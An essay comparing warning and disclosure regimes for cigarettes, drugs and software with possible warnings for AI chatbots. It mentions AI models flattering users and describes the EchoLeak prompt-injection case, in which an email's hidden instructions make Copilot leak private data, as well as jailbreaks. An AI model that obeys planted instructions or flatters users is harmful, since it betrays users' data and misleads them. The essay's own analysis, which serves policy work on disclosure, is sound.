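The United States has struggled to add pictures to the text warnings on cigarette packs. In 2009 Congress ordered the FDA to require nine new text warnings with colour pictures, covering half of the front and back of each pack. A federal appeals court struck down the FDA's first version in 2012, saying the agency had "not provided a shred of evidence" that the pictures would reduce smoking. In 2020 the FDA issued a new version, this time with the stated aim of helping people understand the risks. It was easier to prove that the pictures would do this, and the rule survived a free-speech challenge in 2024.

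*R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration* (Willett, 2026) explains that Congress had listed nine warnings, but the FDA's rule required eleven, most of them in the agency's own words. On August 18, 2026, the federal appeals court in New Orleans left the rule on hold because the companies would probably win on this simpler argument. A court in Georgia had already cancelled the whole rule in 2025 because the FDA hadn't shown the public some of the data behind it. That decision is under appeal. American smokers still see small text warnings from the 1980s, seventeen years after Congress asked for pictures.

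The delay is a strong argument against writing the wording of a chatbot warning into a statute. Cigarettes hurt people in much the same way as they did in 1985, so an old sentence about lung cancer is still true. In 2023 OpenAI warned on ChatGPT's welcome screen that the chatbot had limited knowledge of the world after 2021. If a law had fixed that sentence, it would have been false within a few years, and OpenAI couldn't have removed it until the legislature changed the law.

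### How far the comparison with cigarettes goes

Cigarettes resemble chatbots in that every company's product has the same main fault, no company had to prove its product safe before selling it, and users see the warning constantly. A pack-a-day smoker sees the pack about 600 times a month, and a heavy ChatGPT user might see the warning under the chat box almost as often.

But a cigarette is a single, stable product, and almost every smoker should respond to the warning in the same way, by smoking less. Researchers can therefore judge a label by how many people quit. Most of a chatbot's answers are right, so a warning that only made people use it less could do more harm than good. The paralegal in the earlier example needs to know which 20 answers to check, and a shocking picture would not help her find them. A stark warning makes more sense where stopping is the safest response, as it may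 be for a distressed teenager several hours into a conversation about suicide.

Researchers could also count the people tobacco killed. They compared the smoking habits of lung-cancer patients with those of other patients, and later followed thousands of smokers and recorded deaths among them. The evidence came decades after cigarettes became popular, because lung cancer develops slowly. Nobody has yet made a comparable count of people harmed by chatbots.

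### How a medicine gets its label

Medicines resemble chatbots more than cigarettes do in one important way, because most people who take them benefit. The warnings the law requires therefore need to keep people taking a drug if it helps them.

A company first tests a new drug on people, usually in several stages that end with trials in hundreds or thousands of patients. It then sends the FDA the results and a draft label, a long document that covers who should take the drug, at what dose, and what can go wrong. The most serious dangers go in a "boxed warning" at the top. FDA staff check the data and negotiate the label's wording with the company, which can't sell the drug until the FDA has approved both the drug and the label.

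These trials miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the usual statistical standard, or 1,000 people among a million users. Companies must therefore keep collecting reports after the drug goes on sale. When a company learns of a serious side effect that isn't on the label, it has 15 days to tell the FDA. It must revise the label once there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", without waiting for proof. Normally the FDA approves label changes first, but a company with new information can add or strengthen a warning immediately and ask for approval at the same time.

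Warnings about prescription drugs go mainly to the doctor. American courts call the doctor a "learned intermediary", and in most states a company that has adequately warned doctors has met its legal duty to warn, even if the patient never heard about the danger. A doctor knows the patient's history and other medicines, can weigh the risk against the benefit, and must approve the purchase. The label can therefore be long and technical. Patients get a simpler leaflet with some drugs, including antidepressants.

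The reasoning weakens when companies advertise directly to patients. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a drug company that does this can't always rely on having warned their doctors. AI companies sell directly to the public. Their system cards are long and difficult, like drug labels, but nobody reads them on a consumer's behalf and then decides whether the chatbot suits her.

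### Liability follows the power to change the label

Two Supreme Court cases turned on whether the company could have changed the warning by itself.

In 2000 Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine. A clinician injected her with Phenergan, Wyeth's drug for nausea, instead of giving it by drip, and the drug entered an artery. Gangrene set in, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label warned that this could happen but didn't tell clinicians to use a drip, which is much safer. At least 20 earlier injections had led to amputations. A jury found the warning inadequate and set damages at $7.4 million.

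In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Wyeth argued that it had used the label the FDA approved. The Supreme Court ruled against the drugmaker six to three, because it could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. The majority wrote that a drug's maker bears "responsibility for the content of its label at all times". The Court left an exception for a company with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change.

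Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe movement disorder, after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, for several years. Federal law requires a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label, so the generic's makers couldn't add a warning on their own. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court threw out the women's failure-to-warn claims by five votes to four. Justice Clarence Thomas conceded that from the women's point of view the difference from Levine's case "makes little sense". They could have sued if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name drug.

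The two decisions make sense as a rule about incentives, because it is pointless to punish a company for omitting a warning it wasn't allowed to add. But the rule left most patients without a legal remedy, since about three quarters of American prescriptions were already for generics, and it removed one reason for generic makers to look for new dangers. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers update their own labels, but it withdrew the proposal five years later.

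Chatbot makers, like Wyeth, can change their own warnings. No agency approves those warnings, and OpenAI could change the line under the chat box at any time. A business that builds a customer-service agent on another company's model controls the notice its customers see, but the model's maker knows much more about how the model fails. A court that looked only at who could edit the notice would blame the business. It would be better for the court to also consider whether the maker had told the business what it needed to warn about, as drug makers must tell doctors.

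### Seventy side effects

*Wyeth* gives drug companies a reason to warn early and to warn about everything. Leaving out a side effect can lead to a lawsuit, while adding one to a long list costs the company very little.

For *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling* (2011), Jon Duke, Jeff Friedlin and Patrick Ryan used software to count the side effects listed on 5,602 American drug labels. They found an average of about 70 per label, and one label had 525. Commonly prescribed drugs tended to have longer lists than rarely prescribed ones. Duke attributed much of this to companies' fear of lawsuits rather than to the danger of the drugs.

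The study counted warnings and didn't test what doctors did with them, so it doesn't prove that long lists cause bad prescriptions. But a doctor can't discuss 70 side effects in a ten-minute appointment, and the list gives little help in choosing which five to mention. Some entries are complaints, such as headaches, that patients would have had without the drug.

An AI company that feared lawsuits over every missing warning could similarly list hundreds of subjects on which its chatbot sometimes errs. The list would be accurate, but users would learn no more from it than from "can make mistakes". A targeted warning is useful only because it leaves other things out. Lawyers dislike leaving things out, so courts would have to count a short warning about the largest risks somewhat in a company's favor, even when a smaller risk that it omitted later hurts someone.

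### Did the antidepressant warning cost lives?

The most serious objection to warnings is that they can scare people away from something that would have helped them. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 antidepressant trials covering more than 4,400 children and teenagers. About 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebos. No one in the trials died by suicide. That October the FDA ordered a boxed warning about this risk, with an instruction for doctors to watch young patients closely. In 2007 it extended the warning to people aged 18 to 24.

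The warning had some basis in randomised trials, which most claims about chatbots and mental health lack. But depression is a major cause of suicide. If the warning led doctors to leave many depressed teenagers untreated, it could have caused more deaths than it prevented.

Christine Lu and colleagues looked for this effect in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (2014). They used the records of 11 American health plans, covering about 1.1 million teenagers, 1.4 million young adults and 5 million older adults, to compare what happened after the warnings with earlier trends. By the second year, antidepressant use was 31% below trend among teenagers and 24% below among young adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a sign of suicide attempts, were 22% above trend among teenagers and 34% above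 among young adults. Deaths by suicide didn't change detectably.

Catherine Barber, Deborah Azrael and Matthew Miller replied the same year in *Study findings on FDA antidepressant warnings and suicide attempts in young people: a false alarm?* They argued that poisonings with psychiatric drugs are a poor measure of suicide attempts, because many attempts involve other drugs or methods and some poisonings are accidents. Other national data on young people's self-harm showed no such increase.

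In 2020, Lu and a partly different team estimated that almost 6,000 more Americans aged 10 to 24 died by suicide between 2005 and 2010 than earlier trends would have predicted. They assumed that the suicide rate would otherwise have kept falling as it had before the warnings. Glen Spielmans and colleagues, defending the warning in *Duty to Warn* (2020), objected that such studies can't show that the people who died had gone without antidepressants. They also pointed out that antidepressant prescriptions to young people later rose again and suicides rose with them, the opposite of what the critics' theory predicts.

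Stephen Soumerai, who had worked on both of Lu's studies, led a 2024 review in Health Affairs. It included only studies that had measured trends before the warnings, and most of these found less treatment and worse outcomes afterwards. The review found no sign that doctors had begun watching young patients more closely, which the FDA had wanted.

Whether the warning caused deaths remains uncertain. The trials are better evidence about what the drugs do to patients who take them, but they can't measure what happens to patients who never get a prescription. Studies of whole populations include those patients, but they can't easily separate the warning's effects from those of other changes in the same years.

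The fall in prescriptions is much clearer, and Lu and colleagues found that it extended to adults over 29, whom the FDA's warning never covered. Antidepressant use in that group fell to about 15% below trend. News coverage probably caused much of that drop, since reporters repeated the danger more often than the age limit. An AI company could reasonably worry that a warning about one group or feature would frighten off other users. If it warned that its chatbot can behave badly with people in a mental-health crisis, some people who only wanted help finding a therapist might also stop using it. The warning might still be worth giving, but nobody has measured how many people it would put off.

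### What chatbots lack

The warning system for medicines depends partly on drugs staying the same. Phenergan had been on sale for about half a century when Levine was injured, so decades of reports all concerned the same molecule. But OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT several times in a year, and reports about the flattering version of GPT-4o are little help in predicting how often its successor flatters. Drug-style labels would suit only the faults that persist from one model to the next, such as vulnerability to prompt injection and the weakening of safeguards in long conversations.

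AI companies test their products before selling them, but they mostly test the model rather than its effect on people. A drug trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. The nearest equivalents for chatbots are experiments like those Cheng and colleagues ran on flattery. Flattering chatbots were already on sale by then, and no agency had the power to keep them off the market until the results were in.

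Some customers have staff who can fill the prescriber's role. A hospital that buys a chatbot can have its doctors and security staff read the system card, switch off risky features and decide who may use the rest. Detailed technical warnings make as much sense for these customers as they do for drugs. Most people who use ChatGPT at home have nobody to interpret and act on such warnings for them, so a warning meant for them has to be short enough to use without help.

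AI companies have one advantage over drug makers in counting harms. The FDA relies heavily on reports that doctors and patients choose to send, and most side effects go unreported. A chatbot company has records of many of its users' conversations and knows how many people use its product. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then claimed. But the figure counts everyone who showed these signs, whatever the cause. OpenAI couldn't tell from the conversations alone how many of these people later came to harm, or whether ChatGPT had made that more or less likely.

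## Software: disclaimers for buyers, disclosure among specialists

Chatbots are software, and AI companies adopted much of the software industry's way of talking about faults. Software companies tell buyers that they promise nothing about how well a program works, but they tell security specialists which versions have a flaw, how serious it is and how to fix it.

### What "as is" means

When a business sells goods in the United States, the law adds a promise that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. A seller can cancel this promise by selling the goods "as is". Nearly all software licences contain clauses that shield the seller from liability, according to The Record. Many also cap what the seller owes if the program fails, often at the price of the licence.

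*M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), decided by the Supreme Court of Washington, shows how much such a cap can matter. In July 1993 Mortenson, a construction company, ordered eight copies of a Timberline program for preparing bids. That December it used the program to bid for work at a Seattle hospital. The program displayed the message "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times that day. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the job, and then learned that its price was about $1.95 million too low.

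A Timberline memo dated about seven weeks before Mortenson's order surfaced during the lawsuit. It described a bug that caused "two rather obscure problems" when four conditions coincided, and concluded that the bug didn't appear to be major. Other customers had run into it, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version. Its lead programmer later acknowledged that following the steps in the memo could reproduce Mortenson's error message. Timberline won before trial, so no jury decided whether the bug had caused the low bid.

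Timberline's licence, printed in capital letters on each pouch of diskettes and inside the manuals, limited the company's liability to the fee Mortenson had paid. Mortenson said it never saw these terms, but the court held that it had accepted them by using the software. The court also held that the cap was fair between two businesses, and that a hidden defect discovered after the sale didn't make it unfair. Justice Sanders dissented because he thought the parties had completed their contract when Timberline's dealer signed the purchase order, so the licence was only a proposal to change it.

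The majority's reasoning makes most sense for a defect that neither side knew about. Timberline knew about the bug, yet it owed no more than a seller that had never found it. It could have sent Mortenson a paragraph listing the four conditions, but it had little legal reason to. The 19 error messages were a poor substitute, because an estimator couldn't tell from them that the price might be wrong.

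Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, explains that under the "economic loss rule", someone who has only lost money usually can't sue outside the contract over a company's carelessness. Courts have been more willing to hear cases about physical injuries, such as one in which a faulty heart monitor burned a patient's heart. Musser counts AI models as software. If courts do too, a lawyer fined for citing invented cases probably couldn't recover the money from the chatbot's maker, while the parents of a teenager who died would have a much better chance of suing despite the contract's disclaimers. AI companies therefore have less legal reason to warn about errors that only cost money, which are probably far more common.

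### A warranty against hidden defects

In May 2009 the American Law Institute approved principles for judges to use in disputes over software contracts. Under one of them, anyone who took payment for software would promise that it "contains no material hidden defects of which the transferor was aware", and no licence could cancel the promise. Mortenson would have had a better case under this principle.

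Robert Hillman and Maureen O'Rourke, the law professors who drafted the principles, explained this rule in an article also called *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*. A defect is material if it amounts to a serious breach of the contract, and hidden if the seller knows about it but the user's own testing wouldn't reveal it. A seller could avoid liability by disclosing the defect clearly enough for a reasonable user to understand what it was.

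The rule would have directly rewarded specific warnings. "This software may contain errors" wouldn't have protected Timberline, because it doesn't identify the defect. Disclosing the four conditions in the memo probably would have, though Timberline could also have argued that such an obscure bug wasn't material.

Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports the free operating system Linux, were usually on opposite sides, but on May 14 they sent the institute a joint letter asking it to delay. In *Different Business Models, Common Concerns*, Gutierrez (2009) gave Microsoft's view that parts of the draft departed from existing law and could disrupt a market that worked well. The Linux Foundation (2009) objected that the draft would interfere with open-source licences, which let programmers share and reuse code. CIO reported that vendors and industry groups feared crushing claims because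 software always has bugs. The lawyer Mark Radcliffe complained to CBS News that the meanings of "material" and "hidden" were unclear, given how rough the first version of a program can be. Hillman and O'Rourke replied that the rule only restated existing duties and that sellers who concealed nothing had little to fear.

The institute adopted the principles on May 19, but they are binding only if a court chooses to apply them. By March 2015 no court had cited them as authority in a software dispute, according to *Installation Failure* (Gottlieb, 2015). An earlier model law, which critics considered too friendly to business, had also failed. *What's Software Got To Do with It?* recounts that only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. The lack of reform suited sellers, because courts continued to enforce their existing licences.

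Even if courts had adopted the hidden-defect warranty, it would have done little for many chatbot users. It covered only software that people pay for, and most people use ChatGPT for free. It also covered only defects the seller knew about, so it could have discouraged sellers from testing in the way Polinsky and Shavell describe.

More recent American proposals focus on security. In 2020 a commission created by Congress recommended making software companies liable when attackers exploit known flaws that the companies haven't fixed, and the Biden administration called for a liability law in 2023. Musser objects that such proposals would exempt CrowdStrike, because no attacker was involved when its faulty update crashed computers in 2024 and caused losses of about $10 billion. He also expects that companies would rush out security fixes that introduce other bugs. If such a law applied to chatbots,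 it might make companies take more care over prompt injection, but it wouldn't cover hallucinations.

### How specialists learn about a flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially written message lets a stranger take over a company's server. She privately reports this to the software's vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. The vendor reproduces the problem and works out which versions have it. The vendor or another authorised organisation then gives the flaw a public identifier, a CVE number. When the vendor has written a fix, it publishes the fix with a notice that lists the CVE number, the affected versions and the severity. Security teams can then look for those versions on their computers and update them.

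CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in Log4j, a free component used in an enormous number of other programs. Musser notes that one federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. A general warning that software contains errors would not have helped that agency, which had to know exactly what to look for and what to replace.

Vendors adopted this system partly under pressure. In the 1990s researchers complained that vendors ignored private reports, and some of them began to publish flaws without waiting for a fix. This got the vendors' attention, but it also helped attackers. Deadlines became the usual compromise. CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after reporting it to the vendor, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, normally allows 90 days for a fix.

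A vendor facing a deadline can't keep the flaw secret by staying silent, so it can only try to have a patch ready when its customers hear the news. In the earlier example of two equally flawed chatbots, company A lost money by speaking first. It would have had much less to gain from silence if an outsider had been about to announce the flaw anyway.

### Faster repairs and lower share prices

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw became public. For a vendor with a 2% chance of releasing a patch each day, that would raise the chance to about 5% and cut the average wait from 50 days to 20. Vendors also patched more severe flaws faster. The study was observational, so published flaws may have differed from secret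 ones in other ways that encouraged quick repairs.

Publishing flaws also helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully public flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. This is a good reason to give vendors time to fix a flaw before it is published, but not unlimited time.

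Share prices give vendors another reason to stay silent. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal found that a vendor's shares lost about 0.6% on average when a flaw was announced, or $600 million for a company worth $100 billion. The loss was larger for small vendors, in competitive markets, and when the vendor had no patch ready. Anwar and colleagues (2020) found that the effect depended heavily on the industry and was absent in some.

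According to an MIT website's summary of Telang's work, a vendor's shares also did no worse when a third party disclosed a flaw than when the vendor did. The summary concludes that a vendor does best to include the fix in its next update without mentioning the flaw.

Makers of ordinary software can't always follow this advice, because outsiders may publish the flaw and customers need a reason to install the update quickly. AI companies can follow it more easily. OpenAI, for example, can change ChatGPT on its own servers overnight without users installing anything. Despite the incentive not to disclose flaws, Microsoft has published CVE numbers since 2024 for critical flaws in its online services, even when customers don't need to do anything.

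### Europe's reporting duties

Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. A company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents trigger similar duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

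The company must also inform the affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If it doesn't inform them in time, the authorities can do so directly. The law therefore gives ordinary users some of the benefit of the deadline that researchers had imposed on vendors.

This applies less clearly to chatbots. The Act covers devices, programs, and the online services they can't work without. It probably covers an AI company's phone app or coding agent, but it may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. If criminals were using hidden instructions to steal files through a coding agent, its maker would probably have to report this within a day. If a chatbot invented a court case for an honest lawyer, its maker would have nothing to report, because no attack caused the error.

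### Faults without a fixed version

Prompt injection sometimes fits the CVE system. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, an entry for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security had found and named "EchoLeak". An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak private data, even if the user never clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, which closed one route by which data could leave but didn't make Copilot immune to hidden instructions. Microsoft still warned users about such instructions in August 2026.

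Jailbreaks fit this disclosure process less well because they cannot be fixed by correcting particular lines of code. With an ordinary security flaw, a programmer can usually correct the faulty lines and test that the attack no longer works. After a company blocks a jailbreak, a reworded prompt may still work, so a 90-day deadline may pass without a complete fix.

Hallucinations hardly fit the software industry's system for disclosing security flaws, which gives each flaw its own identifier. Giving each false answer an identifier would produce millions of entries that nobody could use. A company can say that one model's answers contain fewer fake court cases than another's, but it can't tell users that an update will fix the problem, because every version of a chatbot hallucinates.

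A software-style notice would have suited the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because the fault affected a known version for a few days. For lasting faults, a better notice would give the model, the date, the test and the failure rate. Security teams could use these details in much the same way they use a list of affected versions.

### Which browser warnings people heed

Web browsers have tried to warn ordinary users about security for decades, and browser makers can see how users respond. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) uses data recorded by Chrome and Firefox on responses to 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013. Each warning filled the whole page, and users could either leave or click through to the site.

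Users heeded most browser warnings in every category except Chrome's warnings that it couldn't verify a site's identity, which they continued past 70.2% of the time. They continued past 33% of Firefox's warnings of the same kind. When the browser warned that a site might install malicious software or steal passwords, they continued 9% to 23% of the time, depending on the browser and the warning.

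False alarms may explain part of the difference. Warnings about malicious sites were almost always right, while a site can fail an identity check just because its owner set it up badly. The design probably mattered too. Getting past Firefox's identity warning took three clicks, and the browser then remembered the user's choice by default. Chrome required one click and showed the warning again on every visit. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reported that Akhawe and Felt found that people who saw warnings more often paid less attention to them, and that the two researchers advised designers to limit the number.

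Warnings that don't interrupt people have done much worse. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier experiment in which none of 16 participants looked at the browser's lock icon while browsing normally. In another, researchers sent 60 people fake shopping emails. The emails fooled 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning, and nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. The disclaimer under the chat box is much more like the lock icon than like an interrupting warning.

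Laboratory experiments may also underestimate how well warnings work. In one study of identity warnings, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The experiments on chatbot warnings may have the same weakness.

Later work on browser warnings improved users' behavior more than their understanding. A redesigned identity warning in Chrome, with stronger visual cues about the safer choice, raised the share of users who heeded it from 37% to 61%, according to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 people as they encountered real warnings. It noted that better designs had helped, but that earlier research suggested many people still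 didn't understand the warnings. People can press "go back" without understanding security certificates, so browser makers could get more people to heed warnings without teaching them much.

An AI agent can offer a similarly simple choice, for example when it is about to send a bank statement to an address its user has never written to. A full-screen warning that names the file and the address would be specific and rare, and the user could safely press "cancel". Such warnings would fail for ordinary chatbot answers. If one answer in ten is wrong and the chatbot shows a warning before every answer, nine warnings in ten are false alarms, and users will soon click through without reading. To avoid this, the company would have to predict which answers were likely to be wrong. Browsers had an easier job because they could check each web address against a list of dangerous sites.

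### Four products compared

The table sets chatbots beside the three older products. The entries on liability describe American law.

| | Cigarettes | Medicines | Software | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the facts | At first mainly the companies, later also public researchers | The maker and the FDA | The vendor, and outside researchers who find flaws | Mainly the company; outsiders can test the model but can't see most conversations |
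| Who writes the warning | Congress and the FDA | The maker, with FDA approval | The vendor: lawyers for buyers, engineers for specialists | The company |
| Who updates it | Congress or the FDA, very slowly | The maker; generic makers must copy the brand-name label | The vendor, usually with each security fix | The company, whenever it likes |
| Effect on liability | The required label blocks some claims that the company should have said more | An adequate warning to doctors usually protects the maker | Disclaimers usually hold for financial losses, much less reliably for injuries | A specific warning probably helps, but no court appears to have ruled on one after a trial |
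| Effect on behaviour | Small text does little; pictures modestly increase attempts to quit | Can change prescribing a great deal, including for patients outside the warning | Users heed most interrupting warnings about malicious sites; publishing flaws speeds up repairs | The standard notice has small or uncertain effects; nobody has published a test of targeted warnings in everyday use |

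## Whether a shared rule of disclosure can survive competition

Even under a shared rule to warn users, each company could gain a little by making its own warning vaguer or harder to find. Whether the rule lasted would depend on how soon competitors noticed such changes, and on whether the companies earn more when everyone warns than when nobody does.

### Two games

In a hypothetical example, companies A and B sell similar agents to businesses. If both explain which tasks expose an agent to hidden instructions, customers buy more from both because they know where they can use the agents safely. If only one does, some of its customers get nervous and switch to the other. The table gives A's yearly profit in millions of dollars, and B's profits are the same with the roles reversed.

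| | B warns | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A warns | 8 | 4 |
| A stays silent | 10 | 6 |

Whatever B does, A earns $2 million more that year by staying silent. The same is true for B, so both stay silent and earn $6 million each, although they would earn $8 million each if both warned. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The companies may keep to a shared rule of disclosure because they compete year after year. Suppose they agree that both will warn users, and that if either stops, both will stay silent from then on. A company that breaks the agreement gains $2 million in the first year and loses $2 million in every later year. Let d be the value the company puts today on a dollar of next year's profit. In millions of dollars, the later losses are worth 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on, or 2d/(1 − d) in total. The agreement holds if d is 0.5 or more, because the later losses are then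 worth at least as much as the $2 million gain.

The agreement is harder to sustain if a breach takes two years to detect. The company that breaks it then collects the extra $2 million twice, and its losses start only in the third year. It gains 2 + 2d and loses 2d²/(1 − d), so the agreement holds only if d² is at least 0.5, or d is at least about 0.71. A company with a d of 0.6 would keep to the agreement if a breach would be detected after one year, but not if detection took two.

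An established company in a stable market would easily meet both conditions, since it values next year's profit almost as much as this year's. An AI company may not, because if it thinks there is a 40% chance each year that a better model will wipe out the business it is protecting, its d can't be above 0.6. The punishment is also awkward, because B can punish A only by no longer warning its own customers, who did nothing wrong.

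Now suppose the warning is about flattery, and it makes people use every chatbot less. Each company earns $5 million if both warn and $6 million if both stay silent. The threat of a return to silence deters neither company, because both prefer silence. If they coordinate, they will agree to stay silent, as the cigarette companies did in 1953 when they agreed not to advertise any brand as safer.

The game AI companies are in probably depends on the fault and the customer. Prompt injection looks more like the first game, at least for business customers, some of whom already ask suppliers for attack rates. Flattery looks more like the second, since banners warning about it made people slightly less keen to return. This is an educated guess, because nobody has published how either kind of warning affects profits.

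### What companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Their promises included publicly reporting their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so it did not require companies to disclose anything new about the chatbots people were already using.

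*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. At least 11 reported limitations. A company had to describe the limitations of its own model, so a general remark that AI makes mistakes didn't count. OpenAI got points for publishing safety evaluations and adversarial tests but none for reporting limitations or appropriate uses. Apparently a company can publish a lot of test results without clearly explaining what its model is bad at.

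None of the 16 companies earned the point for supporting efforts to help citizens understand the technology and its limitations, the item closest to warning users. A company could earn the points for reporting limitations with a technical report or documentation for developers, so those points don't show that users learned anything. At best, the commitments informed specialists, and some of the companies might have published the same information anyway.

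The promises were also hard to check. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and at first agreed on only about three quarters of the scores, largely because the wording was vague. The White House hadn't set up any way to monitor compliance, and the study appeared two years after the first companies signed. In the invented example, a delay of that length raises the required d from 0.5 to 0.71, and that assumes the company eventually loses something for a breach, whereas breaking these promises carried no penalty.

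### Scores on the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities run, scores AI developers on 100 items about what they disclose.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Scores fell in 2025 partly because the test was harder. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced many items, raised the standard for others and added companies that scored badly, such as xAI. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing the computing power and energy it had used for training. Of the nine companies in both of the last two editions, seven got lower scores, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model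 Transparency Index* (2025) says that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

Even a high score is weak evidence that users get useful warnings. The index has many items on topics like training data and energy, but none on whether a warning appears in the product. In 2025 the researchers also merged the items on limitations into a broader group on risks. The information they look for is mostly useful to other researchers, regulators and business customers.

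The scores are better evidence about what makes companies disclose. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company cares about it, not on industry-wide incentives. If so, a change of management or strategy could reverse a company's disclosure practices.

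Companies seem to have weakened other promises too. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that an outside review had found the leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. These protocols aren't warnings to users, and the report doesn't establish that competition caused the retreat, but the first game predicts such a retreat when nobody punishes a breach.

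### The Frontier Model Forum and the EU's code

The companies already have a non-profit industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, that could write a common rule. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members can use it to share information about risks. It also publishes technical reports, some of which are meant to help members keep their voluntary commitments.

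The Forum's six members had the six highest scores in the White House study, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This doesn't show that the Forum improved their behaviour, because some of the commitments hardly applied to some of the others, such as Palantir and Adobe. Five of the members were also only average in the Transparency Index, which compared them with IBM and other developers.

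The Forum isn't designed to reach users. The White House study counted a forum as a place for sharing risks only if it restricted who could join and what they could do with the information. Those restrictions make sense for a new jailbreak, which members need to hear about before attackers do. They also mean that six competitors can know about a shared weakness without their customers knowing.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, has more legal backing. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act, which bind them whether or not they sign. Article 53 of the Act requires a model's maker to give technical documentation to the businesses that deploy the model, as Secure Privacy explains. The code's transparency chapter includes a standard form for this kind of documentation.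 It encourages companies to consider publishing the information but doesn't require them to.

A hospital that builds a service for patients could learn about a model's limitations, but patients would depend on the hospital to warn them. Companies that signed the code scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index than those that didn't. The code was only a few months old at the time, so the difference probably reflects which companies signed rather than what the code changed.

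The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on disclosure that the public can't see. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask whom companies should publish information for and what decisions it should inform. A user deciding whether to check an answer needs a short warning beside it, but most joint efforts so far have produced documents like test reports, which a regulator needs to decide whether a company tests properly.

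### A promise by the chemical industry

The American chemical industry is the best-studied case of an industry that promised to police itself. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls suggested that most people didn't distinguish between companies. Every company therefore had a reason to want the others to behave better. AI companies are in a similar position when one chatbot's failure makes people distrust all of them.

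In 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association started a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

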